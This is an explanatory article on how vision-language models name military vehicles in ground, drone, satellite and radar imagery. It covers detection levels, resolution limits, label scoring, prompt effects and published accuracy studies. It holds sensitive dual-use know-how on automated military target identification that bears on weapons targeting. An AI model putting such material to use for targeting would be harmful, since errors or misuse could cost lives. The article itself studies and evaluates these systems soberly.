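# How vision-language models misidentify military vehicles in imagery, and how their outputs are validated

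## What does it mean to identify a military vehicle from an image?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a program that takes an image and text as input and either answers in text or scores how well the two match. If a user gives it a photograph of a field and asks what is there, the model may answer that it is a T-72 tank beside a tree line. That answer could be right, partly right (the vehicle is a tank, but a T-90), or wrong (it is a self-propelled howitzer or a bulldozer).

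People were trying to make machines name military vehicles long before VLMs, in a field called automatic target recognition (ATR). Its first systems date from the 1960s. Schachter's textbook *Automatic Target Recognition* (2020) gives the term's narrow meaning as the unaided processing of sensor data to locate and classify targets, where a target is any object of military interest.

Such software is in military use. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), writes that the Pentagon's Project Maven automated the detection of vehicles in drone video, although American agencies still do most imagery analysis by hand. Maven relies mainly on object detection. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* page, the agency is preparing to introduce generative AI.

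### Four levels of naming

A T-72 can be correctly labeled an object, a tracked vehicle, a tank or a T-72, and a system may get the broader labels right but the most specific one wrong. Engineers who work on automatic target recognition (ATR) therefore distinguish four levels. Detection establishes that something of interest is present. Classification puts it in a broad group, such as tracked vehicles. Recognition gives its functional type, such as tank, and identification gives the model, such as T-72.

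In *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the opening chapter of the textbook, Schachter insists that each programme define these terms for itself. In one programme concerned with people on foot, "identification" meant establishing that a person carried a large weapon rather than lumber or a farm tool. A claim that a system identifies vehicles nine times in ten therefore means little until the reader knows what level of detail counts as identification. Even the most detailed identification does not establish whose vehicle it is, since a T-72 may belong to an enemy or to a NATO army.

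How specific the identification must be depends on the user. Pierson says that "tank or truck" is often enough for an analyst, but that targeting requires telling a T-72 from a T-90, a difference that has legal consequences and affects the risk of escalation.

Naming a vehicle more specifically depends on seeing smaller parts of it, which requires a sharper image. John Johnson, an American night-vision researcher, measured how much detail each level of naming needs in 1958. He counted how many pairs of dark and light bars, at the finest spacing an observer could distinguish, would fit across the target. Each pair is one cycle. For a 50% chance of success, his observers needed about 1 cycle to detect a target, 4 to recognise its class and 6.4 to identify it. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) traces what later happened to these figures.

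In a digital image a cycle takes at least two pixels. A vehicle 2.4 metres high would then need to fill about 2 pixels from top to bottom for detection, 8 for recognition and 13 for identification. But an even chance is not much of a chance. A later formula gives the probability of success as

P = x^E / (1 + x^E), with E = 2.7 + 0.7x,

where x is the number of cycles available divided by the number that gives 50 percent. For P to reach 0.9, x must be about 1.75, a factor that Leachtenauer (2003) also gives. Identification nine times in ten thus takes some 11 cycles, or 22 pixels: one pixel for every 11 centimetres of the vehicle's height.

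Johnson knew that his figures would shift with contrast and viewing angle, and he did not expect anyone outside his own branch to use them. They also describe human observers, whose abilities vary a good deal, and a VLM may need more pixels or fewer. The ordering of his figures still carries over to VLMs. If an image lacks the detail that separates two models of tank, a human or a machine can only guess which one it shows, based on the surroundings or on which model is more common.

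### What distinguishes one type from another

The main types differ in a handful of features that a newcomer can learn in a few minutes.

| Type | Tracks or wheels | Turret and gun | Hull | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main battle tank | Tracks | Turret near the middle, long gun reaching past the front of the hull | Low and broad | T-72 |
| Infantry fighting vehicle | Usually tracks | Small turret with a thin cannon | Room for soldiers, usually at the back | BMP-2 |
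| Armoured personnel carrier | Either | No turret, or a very small one | Box-shaped or boat-shaped | M113, BTR-70 |
| Self-propelled gun | Usually tracks | Large turret, often towards the rear, with a howitzer | Engine often at the front | 2S1 |
| Self-propelled anti-aircraft gun | Usually tracks | Wide turret, several thin barrels, often a radar dish | Often borrowed from another vehicle | ZSU-23-4 |
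| Truck | Wheels | None | Cab in front of an open or covered bed | ZIL-131 |

Some of these features are visible from much farther away than others. Foskett, Baldwin and Kubala (1978), in *The Detection Ranges of Features of Armored Vehicles*, measured this for the US Army with scale models of 20 vehicles. Observers walked towards the models in good light, using only the naked eye, and reported each feature as it became visible. Converted to full size, the median distance was 2,800 metres for tracks, 2,600 for the presence of a turret, 2,200 for its position on the hull and 1,200 for the main gun. For the shape of the turret, it was 1,100 metres if the turret was a rounded bowl and 700 if it was a bulky box. Observers could count six road wheels on a tracked vehicle only at about 400 metres, and they could see the drive sprocket, the toothed wheel that moves the track, only at 250.

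Training manuals of the time relied heavily on the small features. In a pilot test that Foskett and colleagues report, several soldiers who had just finished two weeks of vehicle training viewed model vehicles at battlefield distances. They sorted the vehicles into friendly and threat with 60 percent accuracy and named only a third of them correctly, because they had learned cues that they could not see from that far away. Further training at those distances brought their accuracy close to 100 percent.

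The vehicles that are hard to tell apart are neighbours in the table. An infantry fighting vehicle looks like a personnel carrier with a turret and a cannon, and a self-propelled howitzer looks like a tank with its turret further back. The observers noticed the large box at the rear of the American M108 howitzer from far off, but many would not call it a turret until about 600 metres, when they could see the gap between the box and the hull. Manufacturers also make identification harder by reusing parts. The German Leopard tank and Gepard anti-aircraft vehicle have the same chassis but different turrets. Schachter also describes two vehicles with the same upper structure, one on a tracked chassis and the other on a wheeled chassis. When an image shows only the shared part, it contains nothing that distinguishes the two vehicles.

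Trucks pose a different problem, since many have a civilian version. Schachter asks whether a test should count detecting the civilian version as a success or a false alarm, and leaves each programme to decide. Some commercial vehicles, known as "technicals", also carry improvised weapons. The label "truck" is correct for both an ordinary delivery vehicle and a pickup with a machine gun, so it doesn't establish whether the vehicle is military.

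### Where the images come from

A photograph taken from the ground shows a vehicle from the side or front, with its wheels, skirts and gun in profile. Drone video shows it at an angle from above. Video also has many frames, so a feature hidden in one may appear a second later, though motion and compression can blur them all.

A satellite photograph shows mostly a vehicle's roof. An analyst can see the outline, the turret's position and sometimes the gun, but not the road wheels. Users state the resolution of such images as ground sample distance, the width on the ground that one pixel covers. American analysts also grade images from 0 to 9 on the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale, which defines each grade by the tasks an analyst can perform. According to the Federation of American Scientists' page *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales*, at grade 4, where the smallest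 separable detail measures 1.2 to 2.5 metres, an analyst with an ordinary photograph can identify tracked vehicles, field artillery and wheeled vehicles by general type when they stand in groups. Grouping helps because a row of similar shapes in a motor pool gives an analyst more information than one such shape in a wood.

Thermal cameras record heat, so they work in darkness. As Schachter explains, a vehicle's engine, exhaust, wheels and internal heaters each look different depending on whether they are running or have run recently. One tank can therefore produce several quite different thermal images in a day. In the separate infrared list of FAS's *Civil NIIRS Reference Guide*, telling tanks from armoured personnel carriers is a grade 6 task, but the entry specifies "thermally active" vehicles, and cold, parked ones are harder to tell apart.

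Of these sources, synthetic aperture radar (SAR) produces the images least familiar to an untrained viewer. A SAR sensor sends out radar pulses from a series of positions and computes an image from the strength and timing of the echoes. It works at night and through cloud. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) describes SAR images as noisy, often low in resolution and geometrically distorted, and estimates that a human analyst may need months of training and years of practice to tell vehicles apart in them. The radar grades also reflect this difficulty. An analyst can distinguish a tank from a small support vehicle at grade 6 and from a turreted, tracked carrier at grade 7, where the resolvable detail is 20 to 40 centimetres. Identifying individual types of armoured carrier requires grade 9,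 with detail finer than 10 centimetres.

### From a fixed list to free text

A conventional ATR system assigns each object to one of several mutually exclusive classes that its developers fixed in advance. The classes cover only the vehicles of interest to a mission, sometimes with an "other" class for the rest. The classifier gives each class a score, and the scores add up to one, such as 0.80 for tank, 0.15 for personnel carrier and 0.05 for truck. An operator can use the scores to see how close the decision was, or set a minimum score below which the system reports nothing. According to Schachter's chapter, the scores can be treated as probabilities only if the training images resemble those in use, and they are often calculated as if every class were equally common.

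If a vehicle is not on the list, the classifier labels it as something else, or at best as "other", until engineers collect images of it and retrain the classifier. A VLM eases this constraint. *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (Palladino, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a user without technical training defines the classes just before a run by typing a description, supplying a few example images, or both. The paper's 2024 version gives the example of picking out medic trucks among otherwise similar trucks, a distinction that few developers would have assembled a training set for.

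That system still matches objects against descriptions that a user has chosen. A VLM that writes free text can also name things nobody asked about, describe damage or surroundings, and answer follow-up questions, but it lacks two conveniences of the older design.

A VLM that answers freely has no fixed set of labels. It may call the same object "T-72", "T72", "Soviet main battle tank" or "armoured vehicle", and somebody has to decide which of these count as correct. Even spelling can matter. Ramirez and colleagues rewrote the labels of their radar images in the style of Wikipedia, "BMP-2" instead of "BMP2", because models learn from a great deal of Wikipedia text. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues, 2025) tested open-set prompting, in which models were told to "Name the specific vehicle with a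 single response", and found that the answers often differed from the true labels. To score them, the researchers took the word that a model used most often for each true class and matched it to that class. This method can hide misidentifications. If a model wrote "tank" for nearly every howitzer, "tank" could become the accepted name for a howitzer. The paper also tested closed-set prompting, in which the model must choose from a supplied list, with "novel" as an escape option. This makes the labels comparable but takes away much of the model's freedom to describe what it sees.

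A written answer also lacks the score that a classifier gives each class. A sentence naming a T-72 doesn't show whether other vehicles were nearly as likely. A user can ask the model how sure it is, but the reply is also generated text, and its reliability has to be tested separately.

### Counting the errors

Classifying several images of the same vehicle helps correct random errors but not systematic ones. Random errors vary from image to image, as when dust hides the turret in a single frame. Suppose a model must choose between two names and picks the wrong one a fifth of the time, independently in each image. A majority vote over five images is then wrong only about 6 percent of the time. A systematic misclassification recurs in the same direction under the same conditions. If the model labels a certain howitzer a tank whenever the camera is in front of it, five frontal images produce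 five wrong answers and a unanimous vote. Successive video frames therefore do little to confirm one another's labels, because they share an angle, background and lighting.

Testers find such patterns with a confusion matrix, a table that compares the true classes with the classes the system assigned. Here is an invented example for 100 vehicles.

| True class | Labelled tank | Labelled carrier | Labelled truck | Total |
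|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 17 | 3 | 0 | 20 |
| Personnel carrier | 9 | 20 | 1 | 30 |
| Truck | 1 | 3 | 46 | 50 |
| Total | 27 | 26 | 47 | 100 |

The correct answers, on the diagonal, are 17, 20 and 46, which gives an overall accuracy of 83 percent. That figure leaves out most of what a user would want to know. Recall is the share of a class's true members that the system finds. For tanks it is 17 out of 20, or 85 percent. Precision is the share of objects given a label that actually belong to that class. For the label "tank" it is 17 out of 27, or 63 percent. The system therefore misses few tanks, but more than a third of the vehicles it labels as tanks are something else. For trucks, recall is 92 percent and precision is 98 percent, and because trucks make up half of the test, they raise the overall score.

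The table also shows that the system labelled 30 percent of the carrier images as tanks but only 15 percent of the tank images as carriers. This difference suggests a systematic error but doesn't prove one, because all nine mislabelled carrier images might show the same vehicle. To find out, a tester would photograph several carriers again under the same conditions and check whether the system gave them the same labels.

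The labels in the column of true classes can also be wrong. Testers call them ground truth, but Schachter regards those from field collections as expert opinion, which analysts form using whatever instruments and records they have. Vehicles that enter a test site unplanned are especially likely to be mislabeled, and a model that correctly identifies a mislabeled vehicle is marked wrong.

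## How does a vision-language model turn pixels into the name of a vehicle?

Generative VLMs answer in text, writing one word at a time. CLIP is the best-known VLM that only scores how well text and an image match. Many generative models use the image half of a CLIP model to process the input image.

### From pixels to words

According to *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026), a generative vision-language model usually consists of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that many researchers build on, is a simple example.

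Its encoder accepts only images of 336 by 336 pixels, so software first resizes the photograph to fit. The software then cuts the image into 576 patches, 24 across and 24 down, each 14 by 14 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so each patch is a list of 588 numbers.

The vision encoder turns each of these lists into a new list of 1,024 numbers that represents what the patch contains. Each layer of the encoder updates the numbers for every patch using those for all the others. A patch showing a few road wheels can therefore end up with different numbers depending on whether the patches above it show a turret or a cargo bed.

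The connector is a small network that converts the encoder's output into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the photograph as if it were 576 extra words in the user's question. From all of this it calculates a probability for every possible next word:

p(word | image, prompt, earlier words)

The model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, which can be whole words or fragments such as "T" and "72". The program takes the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If it draws at random, the same photograph can produce different names on different runs.

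The probability of a whole name is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose that after "This is a" the model gives "T-" a probability of 0.6, and that after "T-" it gives "72" a probability of 0.7 and "90" a probability of 0.2. The model then writes "T-72" with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and "T-90" with probability 0.12. The 0.42 is the probability of that wording, not of the vehicle being a T-72, since much of the remaining probability may belong to "tank" or "Soviet", which could begin an equally correct answer. Earlier words also change the probabilities. If the answer begins "This is a Russian", "T-72" becomes more probable and "Leopard" less so, regardless of what the turret looks like.

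### How many patches a tank fills

In a satellite image with 0.3 metres to the pixel, a tank hull about 6.9 metres long and 3.6 metres wide covers about 23 by 12 pixels. That is 276 pixels, or about 1.4 patches of 196 pixels each. Depending on where the patch boundaries fall, the hull touches between two and six patches, most of which also contain a good deal of ground. A turret 2.4 metres across would be 8 pixels wide, and the gun barrel would be narrower than one pixel.

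This assumes the image is still its original size. The table compares the satellite view with a close drone frame, in which each pixel covers 2 centimetres, before and after both are shrunk to a width of 336 pixels.

| Image | Hull in pixels | Equivalent in patches |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite, 0.3 m per pixel, original size | 23 × 12 | 1.4 |
| The same, from a tile 1,024 pixels wide shrunk to 336 | 7.5 × 4 | 0.15 |
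| Drone, 0.02 m per pixel, original size | 345 × 180 | 317 |
| The same, from a frame 1,920 pixels wide shrunk to 336 | 60 × 32 | 10 |

Shrinking the drone frame removes about 97 percent of the pixels on the tank, but leaves far more detail than the satellite view. In the shrunken satellite tile, the tank is only 4 pixels wide and fills a small part of one patch. That width is equal to 2 cycles, which by Johnson's figures for human observers is enough to detect a vehicle but not to recognise its class. At the tile's original size, the tank is 12 pixels wide, or 6 cycles, which is almost enough for a 50 percent chance of identifying it.

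Cropping the picture around the vehicle before submitting it avoids the loss of detail from shrinking, although enlarging the crop adds no detail the sensor did not record. Some newer models accept images at their original size. Qwen2.5-VL is one, according to *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026).

The 1,024 numbers that represent a patch are enough to record detail smaller than the patch. Whether the encoder preserves that detail depends on its training, and few training captions are likely to mention the position of a turret 8 pixels wide.

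### Scoring a list of labels

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and another for text. Its developers trained both on pictures and captions from the web, so that a picture and its own caption produce similar lists of numbers and mismatched pairs produce dissimilar ones. To classify a vehicle, a user supplies candidate labels, usually in a phrase such as "a photo of a tank". If v is the list of numbers for the image and t_k the list for label k, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

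s_k = (v · t_k) / (|v| |t_k|)

A function known as softmax then converts the scores into shares that add up to one:

p_k = exp(s_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the function exaggerates differences between scores. In CLIP it is about 0.01, so small differences in score become large differences in share. If a photograph scores 0.27 for "tank", 0.25 for "self-propelled gun" and 0.20 for "truck", the shares are 88 percent, 12 percent and less than 0.1 percent.

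The shares also depend on which labels the user lists. If the user leaves out "self-propelled gun", the share for "tank" rises to 99.9 percent for the same photograph. The model could then label a howitzer "tank" with near certainty because the correct label was not on the list.

A generative model can also score labels. *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman, Zhang and Thomas, 2025) scores each description by the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the description matches the image, p("Yes" | image, question). These scores need not add up to one, so in principle every candidate can score badly. The method needs a separate run for each label and access to the token probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide. The paper therefore also tests showing the model five descriptions at a time and carrying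 the winner into the next round. This takes less computation, but the correct label is eliminated if it loses a single round.

### What the image contributes and what the words contribute

The name that a generative model writes depends on how well the name fits the picture, and also on how likely the name would be in that kind of text anyway. A formula borrowed from probability theory gives the idea:

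p(name | image, prompt) ∝ p(image | name) × p(name | prompt)

The network does not calculate the two factors separately, so this is an approximation. Suppose the picture fits a howitzer twice as well as it fits a tank, but "tank" is ten times as probable as "howitzer" in answers to such a question. The odds then favour "tank" by five to one. The second factor partly depends on how often each class appears in the training data.

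A vision-language model can sometimes guess the answer to a question about an image from the text alone, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it used the image. To remove such questions from their test, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, replaced each image with a white canvas and discarded every question that any of their four models still answered correctly.

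Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred only the part of the image that the question was about and measured how much the probabilities for the next word changed. Across six models and three sets of test questions, those probabilities barely changed for between 40 and 97 percent of the images. Zhang then took 83 images for which one model's output had barely changed, and trained a simple classifier on the output of each model's vision encoder. The classifier could tell blurred images from clear ones 72 to 79 percent of the time, so the encoder output contained information about the blur, but the most probable word changed for only 2 to 11 percent of the images.

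This is good evidence that a fluent answer may depend little on the object in question, but it does not show that the answer is wrong. The rest of the picture may be enough to identify the object, as when a blurred shape stands in a row of clear tanks. On one of the test sets, a model made fewer errors on the images where the blur mattered least. Detecting blur also does not prove that the encoder captured the detail needed for the right answer.

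Misleading wording in a prompt can reduce a model's accuracy more than a poor image does. Yu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL true-or-false questions about the species of birds in photographs, and it answered 71 percent correctly. When they added a misleading remark, such as that the bird "seems to be a black-footed albatross", accuracy fell to 29 percent, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. With multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell only from 74 to 63 percent. An analyst who writes "this looks like a T-72, can you confirm?" makes the same kind of remark, so a "yes" is weak evidence that the vehicle is a T-72.

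Listing the permitted answers in the prompt (closed-set prompting) makes those names more probable, while leaving the answer open (open-set prompting) gives familiar names an advantage. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) compared the two on 31,250 everyday photographs with corrected labels. In the open-set version, they showed the model a few sample answers to set the level of detail, then matched its reply to the nearest of 1,000 class names. In the closed-set version, the prompt listed all 1,000 names.

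Whether a list of names helped depended on the model. GPT-4o scored 81 percent with the list and 78 percent without it, whereas Qwen3-VL scored 71 percent with it and 77 percent without, and LLaVA-OneVision scored 53 percent with it and 71 percent without. Part of the reason is that models sometimes give names that aren't on the list. GPT-4o did this for 5 percent of the images, Qwen3-VL for 10.5 percent and LLaVA-OneVision for 27 percent. But Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision still did better without a list when the researchers matched these names to the nearest listed ones, so a long list itself seems to hinder some models.

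Short lists make the task easier, sometimes much easier. On a sample of 625 images, GPT-4o chose the official label 99.6 percent of the time when the three wrong options were random, 91 percent when they were classes that another model tended to confuse with the right one, and 75 percent when it was given the full list. A model will therefore score much higher on a test that offers "tank, bicycle, ferry, piano" than on one that offers "tank, self-propelled gun, infantry fighting vehicle, armoured personnel carrier", but the higher score is weak evidence of how it would perform in military use.

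The list of names a model chooses from can also lack the right answer, as in older ATR systems. Kisel and colleagues show a photograph that GPT-4o labelled "seagull", which is not among the 1,000 names on the list. Their human annotators, who had to choose from the list, had picked "albatross". Adding an option such as "novel" for objects not on the list helps only if the model uses it.

### Describing first and labelling afterwards

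Some systems use one model to write a free-form description of the image and another to pick a label from that description. *GeoVision Labeler* (Hacheme, Tadesse and colleagues, 2025) does this for satellite images. Kosmos-2 or Llama 3.2 writes the description, and a language model such as GPT-4o chooses from the user's list of classes. If the language model's answer is not on the list, CLIP classifies the image directly.

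The second model receives only the first model's description, not the image. If the description reads "a large armoured vehicle with a turret on a dirt track", it omits the turret's position, which is the best clue for telling a tank from a self-propelled howitzer. The second model can then only choose whichever vehicle is more common in such sentences. If the first model writes "tank" as a guess, the second cannot tell that it was a guess. A reader cannot distinguish either case from a well-founded answer by the final label alone, but can check the description against the image.

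How much this affects accuracy depends on how fine the distinctions are. When the task was to decide whether a piece of a satellite image contained buildings, the best combination reached 93 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for CLIP alone. With 21 types of land use, both reached 71 percent. With 45 types, CLIP reached 61 percent and the best combination 56.5 percent. A description can easily mention buildings, but it may well leave out whatever distinguishes one kind of residential area from another. None of these tests involved vehicles, which are much smaller than the scenes tested. Hacheme and colleagues warn that images under 224 pixels on a side can lack the context for an accurate description.

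Giving the describing model the list of classes made almost no difference to accuracy on the 21 types with Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o, and with Kosmos-2 and GPT-4o it lowered accuracy from 71 to 52 percent. Sorting the images into five broad groups first did not improve the final label either. With Kosmos-2 and GPT-4o, 86 percent of images went into the right group, and the rest could no longer get the right label. Only 66 percent of all images were labeled correctly, compared with 71 percent when GPT-4o chose directly from the 21 labels.

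### Which part of the model limits the result

Nobody has published this kind of component-by-component study for military vehicles, so the best evidence comes from studies on images of birds, flowers, dogs, food and aircraft. As with military vehicles, the classes look alike and differ in small features.

Ghosh and colleagues tested 15 generative models on four collections of photographs. Each question had five options, including four wrong answers chosen to be hard to rule out. Most models did worse than their own vision encoders. Molmo averaged 68 percent, while the CLIP model that supplies its encoder reached 87 percent on its own. Skill at answering general questions about images did not predict skill at naming. CogVLM and a version of LLaVA-NeXT both scored about 48 percent on general tests, but on naming CogVLM scored 77 percent and LLaVA-NeXT scored 58 percent.

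To find out why, they rebuilt LLaVA-1.5, changing one part at a time. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it, except the last, which shows a separate model for comparison.

| Version | Naming accuracy (%) | General questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original parts, no training on captions | 52.8 | 39.3 |
| Connector trained on captions | 57.9 | 41.2 |
| Better language model (Qwen2) | 63.0 | 48.3 |
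| Better vision encoder (DFN-CLIP) | 68.0 | 49.5 |
| Language model trained on captions as well | 73.4 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2-VL | 87.9 | 62.4 |

Each change adds about five points to naming accuracy, so no single part is responsible for the errors. The parts also depend on one another. With the original language model and no training on captions, the better encoder raised the score only from 52.8 to 52.9, presumably because the rest of the system could not use the extra information. The researchers attribute most of the remaining gap with Qwen2-VL to the amount of training data. This is plausible, since Qwen2-VL was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and their own versions on fewer than a million captioned images, but they lacked the computing power to test it. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are small by present standards, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, though the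 dependence between the parts is more likely to still apply.

Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, blame the language model more directly. They asked models about the same image at several levels, from broad biological group down to species, which resembles the four levels of naming in target recognition. Qwen2.5-VL-72B chose the right plant species 55 percent of the time, but got every level right for only 33 percent of the images. Similarly, a model may correctly pick "T-72" from one list and then pick "wheeled" from another, though the T-72 is tracked. Information that separated the classes persisted from the encoder to the last layer of the language model, but the language models did badly on the same classifications in text alone. Rewording the prompts helped little. Tan and colleagues limit this conclusion to open models because they could not inspect commercial ones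 internally.

A language model can also get facts about a vehicle wrong after the vehicle has been recognised correctly. Vo and colleagues distinguished recognition errors from errors in recalling facts about the recognised object, and found both in all four models they studied. A model that correctly names a T-72 may therefore still give the wrong gun calibre in the next sentence.

Yu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on LLaVA's image features before and after the connector, the step that aligns those features with text. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.4 points across five collections, and for birds it fell from 80 to 73 percent. One likely cause is vague captions, such as "a bird on a branch" for a picture of a particular species. Retraining the connector on captions that named the exact class recovered part of the loss.

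In the test most relevant to military imagery, Yu and colleagues used photographs of aircraft taken from above. Simple classifiers trained on the image features of four generative models identified the type of aircraft 89 to 96 percent of the time, while the complete models, answering multiple-choice questions, were right 60 to 71 percent of the time. The encoder's output evidently contained the features that distinguish the types, but the models often failed to connect them with the right name. Yu and colleagues think this is because such specialised images are rare in training data. Further training on specialised images improved the answers substantially.

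The comparison somewhat favours the classifiers, because they had learned from labelled examples of the same aircraft. On ordinary aircraft photographs, some of the complete models did better than the classifiers. Qwen2.5-VL answered 95 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, while the classifier on its features reached 62 percent. However, the classifier had to choose among 100 types and the model among only a few options, which weakens the evidence that the encoder is at fault. The overhead result is harder to attribute to the number of options, because the classifiers did better there despite having more types to choose from. So when a model misnames a vehicle in an overhead image, the image may well have contained enough detail for the right answer.

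## How accurately do the models name vehicles in ground and drone images?

Published accuracy figures for military vehicles range from 1 percent to 100 percent. Much of that spread comes from differences in the tasks. In one test, models had to tell an army lorry from a family car in a sharp photograph, while in another they had to name a vehicle up to five kilometres away. The tests with public results used models from 2025 or earlier, so they are better evidence of what makes naming hard than of how well the best models of late 2026 perform.

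### Military, civilian or neither

The easiest task is deciding whether an image shows a military vehicle at all. Rösch, Deuser and colleagues at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich tested a mid-sized version of the original CLIP on this task in *Zero-Shot Multimodal Deep Learning Models for Military Vehicle Detection* (2023). They collected 5,493 images online: 3,041 of military vehicles, 977 of civilian vehicles and 1,475 with no vehicle. The vehicles were usually centred and filled much of the frame. CLIP had to choose one of these three labels, without naming the type of vehicle.

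With the plain label "military vehicle", recall was 97 percent and precision 86 percent. Rösch and colleagues then wrote five phrasings for each label, such as "armored fighting vehicles, a type of vehicle", and averaged them, which raised both figures to 99 percent. The counts imply that the plain label wrongly marked about 490 of the 2,452 non-military images as military, or 20 percent, and the averaged labels about 34, or 1.4 percent. Rösch and colleagues report that the plain label took 15 percent of non-military vehicles for military, but that figure is based on precision, which is the share of images labeled military that were labeled correctly.

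The 99 percent figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers developed their phrasings on the same images they used for scoring. Colour had little effect on the result, since precision and recall fell only to 98 percent when they converted the images to greyscale.

Video was harder. The researchers took a frame every three seconds from ten YouTube videos, five of Russian vehicles in the war in Ukraine and five of civilian traffic. They summarised each video with the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

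F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

CLIP's F1 score was 0.99 on the photographs with the averaged labels, but between 0.38 and 1.0 on the videos. In the worst of the military videos, CLIP found only half the vehicles. Many of the vehicles were at the right-hand edge of the frame, and the standard software that prepares images for CLIP crops each one to a central square. When the researchers squeezed the whole frame into the square instead, F1 rose from 0.65 to 0.87, so cropping, rather than recognition, caused much of the error. In another video, CLIP missed tanks in the background, and recall was 60 percent. No video mixed military and civilian vehicles, so the perfect precision on three of the military videos is no evidence that CLIP would avoid false alarms in ordinary traffic.

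A harder version of the task uses objects that another program has already misidentified. For *Synthesizing the Kill Chain*, Barkley, George and Barati Farimani (2026) recorded 55 ten-second clips from the video game *Battlefield 6*, showing the view from a small drone. They ran Grounding DINO, a detector that takes a text prompt, on the clips with the prompt "military tank". From each clip, they took the frame with the detector's highest confidence score and gave it to four small open models, two from the Qwen3-VL family and two from Gemma3. The models have 4 to 12 billion parameters, and the researchers compressed them to run on a laptop.

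The prompt told each model that a detector had identified a tank and asked it to confirm or deny this. In 15 of the clips, the object was actually a military lorry, a light armoured vehicle or a piece of construction equipment. Both Qwen models correctly denied that it was a tank in all 15 clips, the larger Gemma model in 14 and the smaller one in 12, so accuracy on these clips ranged from 80 to 100 percent.

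That is a good result against a leading prompt. But "deny" was the right answer to all 15 questions, so a model that denied everything would also have scored 100 percent. The test needed some real tanks to show whether the models could tell the difference. Barkley and colleagues also used only clips in which the detector had found something, so their results leave out vehicles it would have missed.

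### Tanks, infantry fighting vehicles and wrecks

Barkley and colleagues did include real tanks in two other tests. In one, the models classified ten main battle tanks and ten infantry fighting vehicles by type, all of them intact. The prompt defined both types and gave examples. In the other, the models classified 20 operational and 20 destroyed vehicles by condition. The table gives the number of correct answers in all three tests.

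| Model | Non-tanks rejected (of 15) | Fighting vehicles (of 10) | Tanks (of 10) | Destroyed (of 20) | Operational (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 15 | 8 | 9 | 19 | 20 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 15 | 10 | 8 | 18 | 20 |
| Gemma3-4B | 12 | 5 | 6 | 16 | 3 |
| Gemma3-12B | 14 | 10 | 4 | 20 | 8 |

Accuracy in telling tanks from infantry fighting vehicles ranged from 55 percent for the smaller Gemma model to 90 percent for the larger Qwen model. Guessing would give 50 percent. The larger Gemma model scored 70 percent, labelling every infantry fighting vehicle correctly but mislabelling six of the ten tanks as infantry fighting vehicles.

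The same model also scored 70 percent on damage, again with all its errors in one direction. It recognised all 20 wrecks but reported 12 of the 20 intact vehicles as destroyed, so more than a third of its "destroyed" labels were wrong. An analyst who used it to count a unit's remaining vehicles would greatly undercount them. The smaller Gemma model labelled 33 of the 40 vehicles destroyed and scored 47.5 percent, slightly worse than guessing. One Qwen model made one error and the other made two.

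Barkley and colleagues write that accuracy in telling the types apart rose with model size within the Qwen family, but the increase was one correct answer, from 17 to 18. Each class has ten vehicles, so a single picture changes recall by ten percentage points, and the confidence intervals are wide. The gap between Qwen and Gemma on damage is too large to attribute to the small sample, but it may not carry over from the game to real battlefields, where mud, smoke and burnt paint look different. The researchers also did not test the same models uncompressed, so some of the errors could come from the compression.

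### Naming the exact vehicle

Most tests of whether a model can name the exact vehicle, such as a T-72, have used CLIP and its successors, because researchers need only give these models a list of names.

The wording of the candidate labels has a large effect on accuracy. At the Dutch research organisation TNO, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2024), in *Visual prompt tuning and ensemble undersampling for one-shot vehicle classification*, collected about 50 images of each of 13 vehicles, including the T-90, the M1A2 and the M109 howitzer. They kept 16 images per class for training and tested on the rest. With labels such as "a photo of a M1A2", CLIP's average recall was 24 percent, compared with 8 percent for guessing. Adding "a military vehicle" raised it to 32 percent. Adding a short description from ChatGPT, with the country of origin, function, gun, crew and dimensions, raised it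 to 48 percent, twice the first score, with the same model and images.

Few of the vehicles had results close to the 48 percent average. Recall had a standard deviation of 33 points between classes, so CLIP named some vehicles well and others very poorly.

Further training on the 16 images per class raised recall to 82 percent, but when the researchers left one vehicle out of the training, CLIP recognised it only 3.5 percent of the time, although its name was still on the list. The training had made CLIP much like an older classifier, which can name only a fixed set of classes. A more careful method, which used a single picture of the missing vehicle, raised recall for that vehicle to 70 percent.

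A year later the group extended the collection to 18 vehicles, including the T-62, T-72 and T-90, and tested a wider range of models. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy on clear images from 31 percent for one version of the original CLIP to 88.5 percent for the largest version of Perception Encoder (PE-Core), a newer model of the same kind. The version of CLIP from the 2024 study scored 35 percent, while random guessing would score under 6 percent.

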